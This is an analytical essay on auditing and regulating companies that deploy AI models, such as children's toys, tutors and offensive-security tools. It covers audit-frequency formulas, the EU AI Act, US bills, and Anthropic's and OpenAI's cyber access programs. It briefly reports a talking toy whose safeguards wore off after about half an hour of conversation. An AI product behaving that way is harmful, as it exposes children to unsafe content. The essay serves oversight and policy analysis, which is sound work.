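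OpenAI has accepted a larger blind spot for some of its most sensitive products. Amazon (2026) says that customers can use OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model on Bedrock without having to share data with OpenAI. The same is true of two cybersecurity offerings, one of which includes a model trained specifically for that work. Amazon says that both are designed so that no one can access customers' requests or the answers. Automated safeguards can still block a request, and only eligible customers can enrol. But if a security company starts attacking systems it has no permission to test, no reviewer at OpenAI or Amazon can read the conversation to find out. Oversight then depends almost entirely on how well someone checked the company before giving it access, and on whether anyone checks it again.

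## The case for repeat audits timed by risk

People who favour repeat audits argue that products change after approval, and that auditors can find some harmful changes that never show up in API traffic. They also argue that finding these changes saves more than the audit costs. This is plausible for some products and plainly false for others, so the proposal is to time audits by risk.

Few people dispute that products change. The tutoring company got a new model, a new persona, younger pupils and a new owner within a year. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that users also adapt their behavior to a system and find new uses for it, so a product can drift from what an auditor tested even if nobody edits it. It is much harder to know how often these changes do harm.

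Companies can drop some safeguards without changing their traffic to the model, so monitoring that traffic is not enough. Suppose a toymaker pays a contractor to read worrying conversations and phone the parents, then stops paying. The toy sends the same requests and gets the same answers as before, so no classifier will detect the change. A security firm could likewise stop checking whether the person who orders a break-in test owns the network.

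### What an auditor would examine

Whether an audit would catch these changes depends on what the auditor examines. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) divide the audits of a model company into three layers: the model's behaviour, the technical systems around it, and the people who make decisions about it. These layers also suit deployers fairly well if the auditor examines the finished product in place of the model.

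Gomez and colleagues expect findings about a model to go out of date fastest and findings about governance to last longest, so an auditor could repeat the product tests often and the interviews rarely. Infrequent interviews are less safe with small deployers. In a six-person company, for example, the only person who reads complaints might resign.

An auditor checking a talking toy should buy it in a shop, because the maker might send a specially prepared one. The auditor then talks to it for at least an hour, since the GoLabs AI Panda kept its safeguards for the first half-hour. At the company, the auditor compares the current system prompt with the one on file and asks who changed it and why. Anthropic's list of safeguards for products that serve minors is a reasonable starting checklist. It includes age checks, content filters, ways to report problems, guidance for the children, a notice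 that the user is talking to an AI, and a public statement about compliance with child safety and privacy law.

An auditor can check the notice and the public statement in a few minutes. Finding out whether anyone acts on reports takes longer, and the best test is probably to send in a made-up complaint and see who answers. The auditor should also read some real conversations, although the children who had them never expected a stranger to read them. The company could remove names first, but that would also give it a chance to remove the worst conversations.

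Under OpenAI's rules for products that serve minors, customers who "fail to demonstrate compliance" may receive a warning. A toymaker that kept no records could therefore receive one even if an auditor found nothing wrong with the toy.

An auditor at a security firm would mostly match records. The auditor might pick 30 jobs at random from the firm's logs, ask for the client's signed permission for each one, and check that the firm attacked only the systems the client had listed. The auditor would also check which employees can use the model with relaxed safeguards, and whether the API keys of people who have left still work.

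Each auditor also has to leave good notes for the next one. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) recommends keeping the exact test prompts and scoring rules, so that a later auditor can tell whether the product or the test has changed. It also recommends measuring more than one outcome. In tests where models chose which startups to fund, a newer DeepSeek model was much less biased towards graduates of elite universities in how much it gave the founders it funded, but much more biased in which founders it funded. An auditor who repeated only the first measurement would have reported an improvement.

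Companies can already buy something like this for AI agents under AIUC-1, a commercial certification standard. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, the AIUC team first helps the customer fix gaps in its policies and technology. It then attacks the running product to look for data leaks, harmful outputs and unsafe actions. An independent review of the evidence follows. Because the same team helps with the fixes and runs the tests, it has some incentive to find that the fixes worked.

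### How long to wait between audits

A simple formula can show when an audit is worth its cost. Suppose a product undergoes harmful changes at a rate of *r* per year, each change causes *h* dollars of harm per year until someone finds it, and an audit costs *c* dollars and finds everything. If the auditor comes every *T* years, the audits cost *c*/*T* per year. A harmful change is equally likely to happen at any point between two visits, so on average it lasts for half the interval, and the harm comes to *rhT*/2 per year. Adding the two gives:

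yearly cost ≈ *c*/*T* + *rhT*/2

More frequent audits raise the first term and lower the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −*c*/*T*² + *rh*/2, equals zero, which gives:

*T* = √(2*c*/(*rh*))

At this interval, yearly spending on audits equals the yearly cost of the harm that occurs between them. If a scheme spends far more on audits than the remaining faults could plausibly cost, it is auditing too often.

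The formula is an approximation that works when *rT* is small, meaning that a second harmful change rarely happens before the auditor has found the first. Here are three cases with invented numbers:

| Product | Cost of an audit (*c*) | Harmful changes per year (*r*) | Harm per year until found (*h*) | Best interval (*T*) | Audits plus harm, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office summariser | $20,000 | 0.05 | $50,000 | 4 years | $10,000 |
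| Children's toy | $20,000 | 0.2 | $1 million | about 5 months | $89,000 |
| Offensive-security product | $100,000 | 0.3 | $50 million | about 6 weeks | $1.7 million |

A four-year gap between audits is so long for the office summariser that it may be better not to re-audit it at all. Suppose the company sells it for five years. The best time for a single re-audit is halfway through, when there is a 12.5% chance that something has gone wrong and two and a half years of harm left to prevent. That audit saves about $15,600 on average but costs $20,000, so people who want audits timed by risk should agree in this case with people who want a single check and no re-audits.

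By contrast, auditing the toy once a year would bring the total to $120,000, about a third more than auditing it every five months. Never auditing it would be far worse, unless parents or journalists found the faults quickly.

An offensive-security product, which attacks clients' systems with their permission to find weaknesses, would need eight or nine audits a year at a cost of about $870,000. With one audit a year, the total cost, including harm, would be roughly $7 million. But most of that harm would fall on the people whose systems were attacked, so the firm would be unlikely to volunteer for the audits, and many small security firms could not pay for them.

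If each audit took three weeks, auditors would be at the security firm about half the time, and it might be simpler for one of them to stay. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that every US nuclear power plant has at least two resident inspectors.

*When Should the FDA Inspect Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Facilities* (2023) models drug factories in more detail and reaches a similar result. In its model, the best time to inspect comes earlier as the penalty for a manufacturing failure rises.

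Monitoring allows a longer interval between audits. If it promptly catches three quarters of the harmful changes, only a quarter are left for the auditor to find. Replacing *r* with *r*/4 in the formula doubles *T*, so the toy then needs an audit about every 11 months and the offensive-security product about every 12 weeks.

Because of the square root, monitoring has to be extremely good before it can replace audits of the riskier products. To stretch the toy's interval to about four and a half years, monitoring would have to catch 99% of harmful changes. That seems very unlikely if the toy is for children under 13, because OpenAI requires zero data retention before a company processes those children's personal data. It also seems unlikely for faults like the unpaid contractor. Even mediocre monitoring would strengthen the case against re-auditing the office summariser at all.

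### What the formula leaves out

Nobody knows the true values of *r* and *h*, and it is hard to put a monetary value on the harm a toy might do to a child. Because the formula takes a square root, moderate errors add fairly little to the total cost. If the estimate of harm is four times too high, the auditor comes twice as often as necessary, and the total cost is only 25% above the minimum. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of 100, the interval is wrong by a factor of ten and the total cost is about five times the minimum. An error of that size seems quite possible for an offensive-security product, where misuse of one tool could do no damage or shut down a hospital. The formula is therefore better for sorting products into broad groups than for deciding that a particular firm should be audited in six weeks.

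Audits also miss violations. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models an inspector who catches a violation only with some probability, so a clean audit does not establish that the company complied. Suppose each audit has a 50% chance of finding a given fault. The average fault then lasts one and a half audit intervals instead of half of one, which triples the harm. In the toy example, the best interval falls from about five months to three.

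In that situation it may be better to pay for a more thorough audit. In the toy model, the lowest total cost is about $126,000 a year with an auditor who charges $40,000 and finds every fault, and about $155,000 with one who charges $20,000 and finds half. Even the $155,000 figure assumes that each visit offers a fresh chance to find the fault. If every auditor runs the same short test, they will all miss the same problem.

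The formula also treats *r* as fixed, though a company that expects an audit may take more care. If so, audits are worth more than the formula implies, and how much more depends on what happens to companies that fail them.

The cost *c* should include the deployer's own time. On a five-month schedule, three weeks of preparation per audit would take more than 2% of a six-person toymaker's working year.

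A higher audit cost, *c*, gives a longer interval, so a company could get fewer visits by keeping chaotic records and replying slowly. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023) finds a similar effect in a more general model, where those who raise the cost of inspecting them might escape inspection altogether. One solution is to calculate the interval from the cost of auditing a well-organised company and bill disorganised companies for the extra hours.

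### Scheduled, random and triggered audits

The formula assumes a fixed schedule. Charnock and colleagues, who write about audits of model companies, say this lets both sides plan and lets evaluators compare results over time and check whether the company fixed earlier faults. But it also gives the company time to prepare. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018), a field experiment with fish vendors, found that hiding was about 3.5 times as common when inspections were frequent and predictable.

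Random audits are harder to prepare for. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) describes a "memoryless" plan in which the chance of an inspection at any moment does not depend on how many the company has already had, so the company can't relax after passing one.

Random visits leave some very long gaps, and a harmful change is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. With the same number of audits per year, the average fault therefore lasts *T*, compared with *T*/2 under a fixed schedule, and the harm doubles. Purely random audits are worth it only if companies would otherwise hide a lot. A compromise is to audit on a random day within each fixed period. The average fault then lasts about 0.58*T*, only slightly longer than *T*/2, though a company inspected early in one period knows it won't be inspected again until the next.

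Charnock and colleagues warn that truly unannounced reviews can be burdensome, because a model company may need time to arrange vetting, supervision and access to its systems. Deployers' products are often much easier to test without warning, since anyone can buy a toy or subscribe to a tutoring app. An auditor could test the product at random times without telling the company, and make an appointment only to see records and interview staff.

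An audit can also follow a particular event. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, an early proposal aimed mainly at AI labs, wrote that a new system prompt could change a system's capabilities enough to warrant a repeat audit. They also recommended auditing any decision that expands what a system can reach or do. For deployers, sensible triggers would include:

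- a new group of users, especially younger children;
- new abilities, such as web access, memory between conversations, or permission to act without asking;
- a different underlying model;
- the loss of a safeguard, such as an age check, or a switch to zero data retention;
- a new owner, or the resale of access to other companies;
- broader permissions, such as a move up the three access tiers that Anthropic introduced in its Cyber Verification Program in October 2026;
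- a serious incident, a stolen API key, or a sudden rise in complaints.

Triggered audits focus the auditor's time on what has changed, and they can be narrow. If the tutoring company starts serving nine-year-olds, the auditor can test the tutor with younger children's questions and leave key storage for a later audit. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the auditor usually depends on the company to report the triggering event, and that an incident may trigger an audit only after the harm is done.

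The model company could report some of these events, since it knows which model a deployer uses and what permissions it has. The deployer may not know that its model has changed. Facchini describes how, in October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced this in a changelog but did not indicate it in the model's responses. Facchini wants deployers to treat such a redirect, a retirement notice, or a change in the fingerprint (a code that identifies the setup that produced an answer) as a reason for a new audit.

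Requiring a full audit for every new model would create a long queue, because when OpenAI shuts down GPT-5, every product still using it will need a replacement model at the same time. A more practical rule would be to rerun a stored set of test conversations automatically and send an auditor only if the answers get worse.

Someone also has to decide which changes are large enough to require a new audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that each certificate list the conditions it rests on, such as the model version and safety configuration, and specify what would require a new evaluation. But it acknowledges that there is no consensus yet on what should trigger re-certification. A certificate for the maths tutor might cover its use on GPT-5 by pupils aged 13 to 15. It would lapse if the company opened the tutor to nine-year-olds, but not if the product manager made it friendlier. The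 company would see no reason to report that edit, and only a scheduled or random audit would be likely to find it. So audits triggered by reported changes work best as an addition to regular ones.

### How often others propose to audit

Most published proposals on audit frequency concern companies that develop AI models. Gomez and colleagues report that internal auditors across industries typically review high-risk areas about once a year, moderate-risk areas every 12 to 24 months, and low-risk areas every 24 to 36 months. Gomez and colleagues suggest quarterly or semi-annual audits for the highest-risk areas of a frontier AI company or after a serious incident, but warn that audits this frequent take staff away from safety work.

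*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes auditing things more often the faster they change. Auditors would examine slow-changing things like governance and safety culture in depth once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they happen, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest. Charnock and colleagues go further and recommend that evaluators work inside model companies continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. They also cite an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

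These intervals would not suit ordinary deployers. A fault at a model company can affect thousands of products, so *h* is far higher than for an office summariser, and the company can afford a much larger *c*. An offensive-security firm may be closer to a model company in this respect than to most other deployers. The proposals are more useful for their structure, which in every case combines regular reviews with extra ones after important changes.

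There are fewer precedents for companies further down the chain. New York City has required independent bias audits of AI hiring tools since July 2023, and Facchini notes that a result counts as evidence for up to a year. Facchini argues that a time limit is the wrong kind of limit, because the model company can change or retire the model at any time. He would tie re-audits to those changes instead. But a rule based only on model changes would not trigger a re-audit of the toymaker that stopped paying its contractor.

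AIUC-1 has a shorter cycle, with third-party tests for harmful and out-of-scope outputs at least every three months, according to *What is AIUC-1* by CompliancePoint, a firm that sells compliance services. That is more often than the formula suggests for the toy, but repeating these tests should cost much less than a full audit.

Google already re-audits other companies' software on a large platform, though it checks data security and not what an AI product tells its users. Under Google's *Annual Recertification*, apps with permission to use especially sensitive data, such as a person's Gmail messages ("restricted scopes"), must pass a security assessment every 12 months. Google sorts the apps into tiers and can move an app to a higher tier the following year, but an app that reaches tier 3 stays there. Google also has a tool that reduces the number of checks for companies with certain certifications,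 which lowers *c* without lengthening the interval.

An app that reads someone's email through Google must be checked every year, but a talking toy built on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models has no deadline for another review.

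## The case for putting deployers under public regulators

OpenAI and Anthropic could set toymakers a deadline for re-audits at any time, but neither has. This doesn't surprise people who want public regulators to oversee deployers. They argue that a company that earns money from every request a toy sends shouldn't decide how often the toy is inspected.

### What a model company cannot do

Suppose a toymaker spends $2 million a year on a model, and an audit finds that its safeguards are poor. The model company can cut it off and lose the $2 million, or ask for improvements and keep the money. If it cuts the toymaker off, a less strict competitor may have the account within a week. Most model companies would probably act in a really bad case, since newspapers might name them. This conflict of interest matters more in borderline cases, and in deciding whether to look for faults. Under a law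 that binds the whole industry, a model company loses much less revenue by being strict, because customers can't escape the rules by switching.

A model company can also compete with the deployers it audits. If it sells its own tutor, for example, auditing a rival tutor would let it read that product's system prompt and complaints. A regulator has no competing product, although it may face pressure from a government that wants the AI industry to grow.

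A model company's right to audit comes from a contract. If a toymaker that uses its model won't hand over the complaints it has received, the model company can warn the toymaker or end its access, after which it has no leverage left. It can't search the toymaker's office or question a former contractor who never signed anything.

Public inspectors can get much more access. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU AI Act in July, lets officials of the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, enter business premises, copy records, seal rooms and ask staff for explanations. They can also order a company to preserve data. A company that refuses an inspection can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. The AI Office has these powers only over certain products, mainly those that a model company builds on its own model.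 National authorities supervise most of the rest and can get access to documentation, data sets and source code, according to the European Commission.

Model companies also have no control over products built on other models. A toymaker that loses access to OpenAI's model can buy access to another company's, or download an *open-weight model*, which its developer has published for anyone to run. If the toymaker runs that model on its own servers, no model company can see the traffic or revoke access. A regulator can stop sales of the toy whichever model it uses.

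Finally, outsiders can see and check more of what a regulator does. The AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches, including the names of the parties and any penalties, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the Office's fines. Anthropic, by contrast, publishes only the total number of its bans.

### Duties for deployers or duties for model companies

The law could bind deployers directly, or bind model companies and leave them to police deployers. Williams and colleagues compared these approaches and some softer measures in March 2025 and found problems with all of them. Their paper excludes companies that use a model unchanged but counts prompting as modification, so it is unclear whether the paper covers a toymaker that only writes a system prompt.

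The law could directly require deployers to register with an authority, test modified models for new dangers, replace any safeguards they have weakened, and report incidents. The regulator could then act against a dangerous product without waiting for the model company. Honest deployers would know what the law requires. Even registration alone would help by giving the regulator a list of who is building what, much like the list of children's products that R.J. Cross of PIRG wanted from model companies.

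Aviation offers a precedent. A company that wants to make a major change to a certified aircraft needs a supplemental certificate, which covers the effect on the whole aircraft as well as the new part. Minor changes get much less scrutiny.

The main difficulty is the number of deployers. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, through which companies can modify OpenAI's models, grew from more than 1,000 customer organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023. Williams and colleagues expect that some small companies would leave the market if they had to pay for compliance, and that others would ignore the rules in the hope that nobody would check. Some would also struggle to comply even if they tried. Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can accidentally weaken its safeguards, and a company with only API access may not be able to find or repair the damage.

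If the law instead put the duties on model companies, they would have to vet customers before letting them modify a model, monitor those customers, and revoke access for any that broke the rules. They could also refuse customers that had broken the rules before, though Williams and colleagues note that this would require a central register. A register would be valuable because a toymaker banned by one model company can currently apply to the next. Model companies already do some of this voluntarily, and there are few enough of them for a regulator to watch. The EU puts similar duties on sellers of chemicals that can be turned into explosives, who have to check that buyers have a legitimate purpose and report suspicious transactions.

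The regulator might still be unable to act against a deployer that did something dangerous. Model companies might respond to the duty by banning anything doubtful, or by storing customers' conversations for longer. A model company might set up a subsidiary to make modifications that the law forbids it to make itself. Many of these duties are also impractical for open-weight models.

Governments could also leave the rules mostly alone and either clarify how tort law, under which people sue for harm caused by carelessness, applies to deployers, or publish voluntary guidance. Tort law can deal with harms that no legislator foresaw, and it doesn't punish a company for risks that never materialise. But a parent would have to prove that the toymaker was careless and that this caused the harm, while the toymaker holds nearly all the evidence. Guidance needs no new legislation and lets a government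 try out a requirement before making it compulsory. Courts might also use it to decide what counts as reasonable care. But a six-person company may never read it.

Williams and colleagues recommend guidance now, duties on model companies when legislation arrives, and direct duties on some deployers only if harm continues. They are cautious partly because verifiable examples of harm from modified models were "surprisingly scarce". That is a fair reason not to rush, though they add that harms are hard to trace to modifications.

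They also sketch how narrow the direct duties could be. A company would have to register and show that its risks were acceptable if it modified an already regulated model and either knowingly weakened the safeguards significantly or had other reason to believe it had created an unacceptable risk. This would probably cover a security firm that trained a model to be much better at breaking into networks. It would rightly exclude the recipe app, but it would almost certainly exclude the talking bear too, since the bear's maker may have changed only the system prompt. To cover the bear, a regulator has to consider who uses the product and what for.

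### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sorts products largely by their use, and most of its duties for deployers' products concern uses it classes as high-risk. High-risk areas include employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and education, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a toy, for which existing safety law requires an outside assessment.

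A tutor that only answers maths questions may fall outside the list, but one that also decides which pupils move up to the advanced class is probably high-risk. The duties then fall on the tutoring company, as the tutor's "provider", rather than on OpenAI.

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a company also becomes a provider if it puts its name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or turns an ordinary AI system to a high-risk purpose. A school that adapted a general chatbot to mark entrance exams would probably take on a provider's duties. The chatbot's original provider would have to supply documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses beforehand. This exception gives cautious suppliers a reason to rule out such uses in their terms.

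A company whose model goes into a high-risk product must also agree in writing what information and technical access it will give the product's maker. This should help deployers, who can't see inside the model.

Separate duties apply to providers of general-purpose models. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of that computing power, according to Williams and colleagues, so ordinary deployers will fall far below the threshold.

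The Act requires the provider of a high-risk product to collect and analyse data on the product's performance throughout its life, so that the provider can judge whether it still complies (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72* reproduces the text). The company does this monitoring itself, though, and the person doing it could be the product manager who told the tutor to behave like a friend. The European Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance on how to carry out the monitoring.

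For some products, the Act also provides for repeat audits and revocation. Certificates from outside assessors last at most four years for the listed uses and five years for products under existing safety law, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 44*, and can be extended only after a new assessment. The assessor can suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate early if the product no longer meets the requirements and the company misses a deadline to fix it. The assessor must give reasons, and the company can appeal.

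By the earlier formula, either period is far too long to leave a talking toy unaudited. Assessors partly fill this gap by periodically auditing the company's quality management. The bigger weakness is that few deployers will need a certificate. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, currently require an outside assessor. The tutoring company would assess itself, so it would have no certificate that could be revoked.

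Toys are more complicated because, under the July amendments, AI that only provides assistance or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The amendments don't settle whether an obscene conversation endangers a child's health. Even if it does, a toymaker may be able to avoid the outside assessor by following official technical standards. Offensive-security products don't obviously belong to any of the listed areas.

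National authorities have strong powers to take products off the market. If an authority finds that a risky AI system breaks the AI Act, it can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system, and can restrict or ban it if the company does too little, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 79*. The authority must pay particular attention to risks to vulnerable groups, which should include children. Springlex's *Article 82* (2024) also requires authorities to make companies fix high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous.

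At present, however, there are few rules for a deployer's product to break, because the amendments postponed the high-risk duties:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI; national powers over risky systems |
| December 2, 2026 | Bans on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material, including systems that lack reasonable safeguards against it |
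| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for the listed uses, including education |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under existing safety law, including toys |

High-risk products on sale before their compliance date are exempt from the new duties until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A tutoring company that launched its class-placement feature in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties by leaving the design alone, which would give it a reason to put off improvements. But OpenAI would eventually retire the model behind the feature, and the company's exemption would then depend on whether switching to a new model counts as a significant change. In June 2026 the AI Office was still writing guidelines on the closely related idea of a "substantial modification", according to CERRE's *Evolving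 AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

### Toy bans and federal bills in the United States

The most direct new American rules for deployers are the bans on chatbot toys in California and New York, though New York's may not be law yet. Common Dreams described it as enacted, but the National Law Review reported only that lawmakers had passed it. A bill in Congress would ban chatbots in toys nationwide.

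A ban is easier to enforce than ongoing oversight because inspectors don't have to read system prompts or work out how often to visit. They only need to find out whether a toy in a shop has a chatbot in it, whichever model it uses. But a ban treats a toy that keeps its safeguards for hours the same as one that loses them after 20 minutes. The same chatbot in a reading app on a tablet would presumably stay legal, since an app is not a toy. California's ban is also temporary. When it ends, the state will have to decide what a toymaker must show before it can sell again, and it will have little inspection experience to draw on because the toys were off the market.

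The main federal proposals cover companies that develop models. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The June draft behind the bill covered only developers with gross revenue above $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft would exclude the six-person tutoring company, and it would also exclude a huge toymaker unless the toymaker trained its own frontier model.

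Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described two other proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. None of the three proposals was law as of December 4, 2026.

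These laws would affect deployers indirectly. A security firm couldn't build on a model the government had blocked, and a model company facing liability would have more reason to check its customers. But none of the proposals, as described, would have regulators inspect the toymaker. To oversee companies like that, the United States still relies on general consumer protection and privacy law, which enforcers usually apply after the harm has happened.

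### Speed, staff, overlap and small firms

The EU's record supports the complaint that public rules are too slow. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but legislators have since delayed its duties for the listed high-risk uses by 16 months because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. By contrast, OpenAI gave its customers 30 days' notice of its latest rules. Capitol Releases quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI policy group Fathom, as arguing that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". He prefers competing independent verifiers who answer for real-world outcomes.

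Some public rules take effect faster. In July 2026, the EU published its ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual images, and the ban took effect in December. A narrow prohibition like this doesn't need years of work on technical standards. For broader duties, legislators could require companies to keep their safeguards working and to retest after major changes, while officials set out the details of the tests in guidance they can update.

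A shortage of inspectors may be harder to fix. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a proposed US check on new frontier models would be only as good as the staffing and tools of CAISI, the federal agency in charge. That check would involve roughly five companies. There are far more deployers, and no regulator is likely to have the staff to visit them all. It would have to concentrate on complaints, incidents and the riskiest products, and accredit private auditors for much of the routine work, as the EU does with its outside assessors. Some of the conflict of interest then returns, because the companies under inspection pay the auditors, though the regulator can take work away from an auditor that does it badly.

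Duties can also overlap. The tutoring company might have to explain its age check to OpenAI, a data protection authority and a national AI authority, each with its own form. The European Union has tried to reduce overlaps between its own laws. By August 2027, the Commission must identify where product safety law already gives equal protection, and it can then limit the matching duties under the AI Act. Products that meet certain requirements of the EU's general cybersecurity law also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. These measures don't cover private audits by model companies, but OpenAI could agree to accept a regulator's findings in place of its own audit.

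For small firms, the EU has mostly cut paperwork. They can use a simplified form for their technical documentation and meet parts of the quality management rules in a simpler way, but they must still provide the same level of protection. Keeping that requirement seems right. Williams and colleagues point out that a company's size is a poor guide to its risk, and a six-person toymaker can sell an unsafe toy to as many homes as its factory can supply.

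Unclear rules may burden small firms more than the duties themselves. Schnurr, a research fellow at CERRE, argues that clearer rules on substantial modification and changes of purpose would reduce legal uncertainty and help put responsibility on whoever can best manage the risk. A large education company can pay a lawyer to work out whether switching from GPT-5 to GPT-6.1 Sol makes its tutor a new product in law, but the six-person company has to guess before GPT-5 shuts down.

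## How requirements differ between security firms, children's products and ordinary apps

Most public duties haven't started yet, so for now deployers mainly have to follow the model companies' own rules, which vary widely. A security firm may have to send Anthropic a redacted test report and prove that its testers hold professional certificates, while a toymaker may only have to enter a credit card number and tick a box.

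Much of the difference comes from which companies have to ask for permission. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models block a lot of security work by default, so a security firm has to explain itself before it can do its job, while the same models will chat with a four-year-old without anyone's permission.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

On October 6, 2026, Anthropic split its program for security work from one level of access into three. The program is for people whose legitimate work Claude, Anthropic's model, would otherwise block. Reviewing code and patching known flaws don't require it.

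*Defense Access* covers work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Individuals and organisations can apply, and there is no default limit on users. *Red Team Access* is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission, and up to 75 people can use it. *Specialized Access* is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks, and up to 25 people can use it. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government. Denial-of-service attacks, extortion and the mass destruction of data remain forbidden in every tier.

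When a penetration-testing firm applies to Anthropic for Red Team Access, accreditation as a testing company is enough evidence, as is a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A firm without either of these or comparable proof must have been in business for at least a year, employ two testers with certificates in offensive security, and supply a redacted report, contract or client reference from the last 12 months. Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

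Security firms must provide far more evidence than makers of children's products, but it mainly shows that they are good at security. Criminals also find vulnerabilities, and a patient one could earn a CVE credit. The requirement to run background checks on staff comes closest to testing honesty, but Anthropic relies on the firm's own statement that it has run them.

For Defense Access, the firm must also state that it uses a second log-in step and replaces its API keys at least every seven days. For Red Team Access, it must state that it also has phishing-resistant log-ins, devices that the firm controls, and limits on outgoing network traffic.

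Anthropic can check some of this itself. The relaxed safeguards work only in *workspaces*, separate areas of a customer's account, that meet the program's requirements, according to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*. If the firm goes over its limit of 75 users, every workspace loses the special access until the firm is back under it. Administrators count towards the limit even if they never run a test. This is a little clumsy, but it gives Anthropic a continuous check that needs no auditor.

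The first approval covers only work on the firm's own systems, which is not much use to a company that tests other people's. It needs a separate approval for each service or product it offers to customers. Anthropic currently accepts two types:

- In a *managed service*, the firm's staff use Claude and the customer receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed.
- In a *constrained product*, customers use the firm's software but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts these only for defensive work, and only if it can retain the data.

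The program does not yet have a way to approve products whose customers can prompt the model, and selling an unapproved service is grounds for removal.

An offensive-security product that attacks clients' networks automatically, like the one that needed an audit every six weeks under the earlier formula, therefore can't currently get relaxed safeguards from Anthropic. The firm could instead apply to run the same tests for clients as a managed service. This distinction seems sensible because a person reviews every job in a managed service, though the firm could quietly stop doing the reviews.

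Customers of some third-party platforms that run on Claude can apply for Defense or Red Team Access in their own names. Anthropic then checks the organisation that will use the permission, which addresses the passing on of access more directly than a rule against resale does.

Anthropic requires data retention from everyone in the program by default. An organisation that already has an exemption for the most capable models can join with zero data retention, but only for internal work. Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. Narrowing is useful because Anthropic could move a firm from Red Team to Defense Access without stopping all of its security work. But the program has no fixed renewal date, so a small firm that qualified with a redacted test report from the previous 12 months could still have access five years later without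 submitting another.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, has had two tiers since August 2026, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for jobs like authorised break-in tests. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a company fills in a form and goes through a business identity check, and OpenAI then decides which tier it qualifies for. Even a company with Red needs another approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's newest security model, and by default can reach it through the API only from approved network addresses.

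The contract goes further than Anthropic's published rules by requiring a customer to tell OpenAI about any material change to what it wrote on its form for as long as it uses the program. Failing to report a change counts as a material breach, as does giving false information. If the twelve-person firm told OpenAI that it tests only its own software and then starts testing hospitals, it has to report that. The weakness is that if the firm says nothing, OpenAI has to find out some other way.

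OpenAI can also demand new documents or assurances as a condition of continued access, add requirements, or end access without a refund. It may take any action it considers necessary to protect its services "or its business", a much wider power than acting on a violation. If someone else claims damages because a customer broke the program's terms, the customer has to cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual cap on the customer's liability doesn't apply. That should worry a large consultancy, though it matters less to a firm with few assets.

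The standard program bars customers from reselling access, building it into a product or otherwise extending it to outsiders. OpenAI's definition of internal use also excludes "externally offered security services", which seems to rule out the twelve-person firm's main business. The firm would have to join a separate partner program, which OpenAI launched in June 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

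OpenAI offers partners two routes that closely resemble Anthropic's. Partners can provide customers with a product that has bounded workflows and selected outputs, or with a managed service in which the partner's trained staff operate the model and the customer receives the result. In both cases the partner keeps the access to the model itself, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). The partners include large companies such as Accenture, IBM and Cisco, and specialists such as SpecterOps.

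The two companies differ more in how they check these products. OpenAI's engineers help a partner build and validate its product, including the safeguards, before launch. This is fairly close to the pre-launch review OpenAI abolished for ordinary apps in 2022. Anthropic asks for a written description of the product and a company officer who will sign off on it, and aims to decide in about a week. OpenAI's approach probably finds more faults, but a small firm can't rely on it when planning, because OpenAI contacts only the applicants it thinks are a good fit and promises no timetable.

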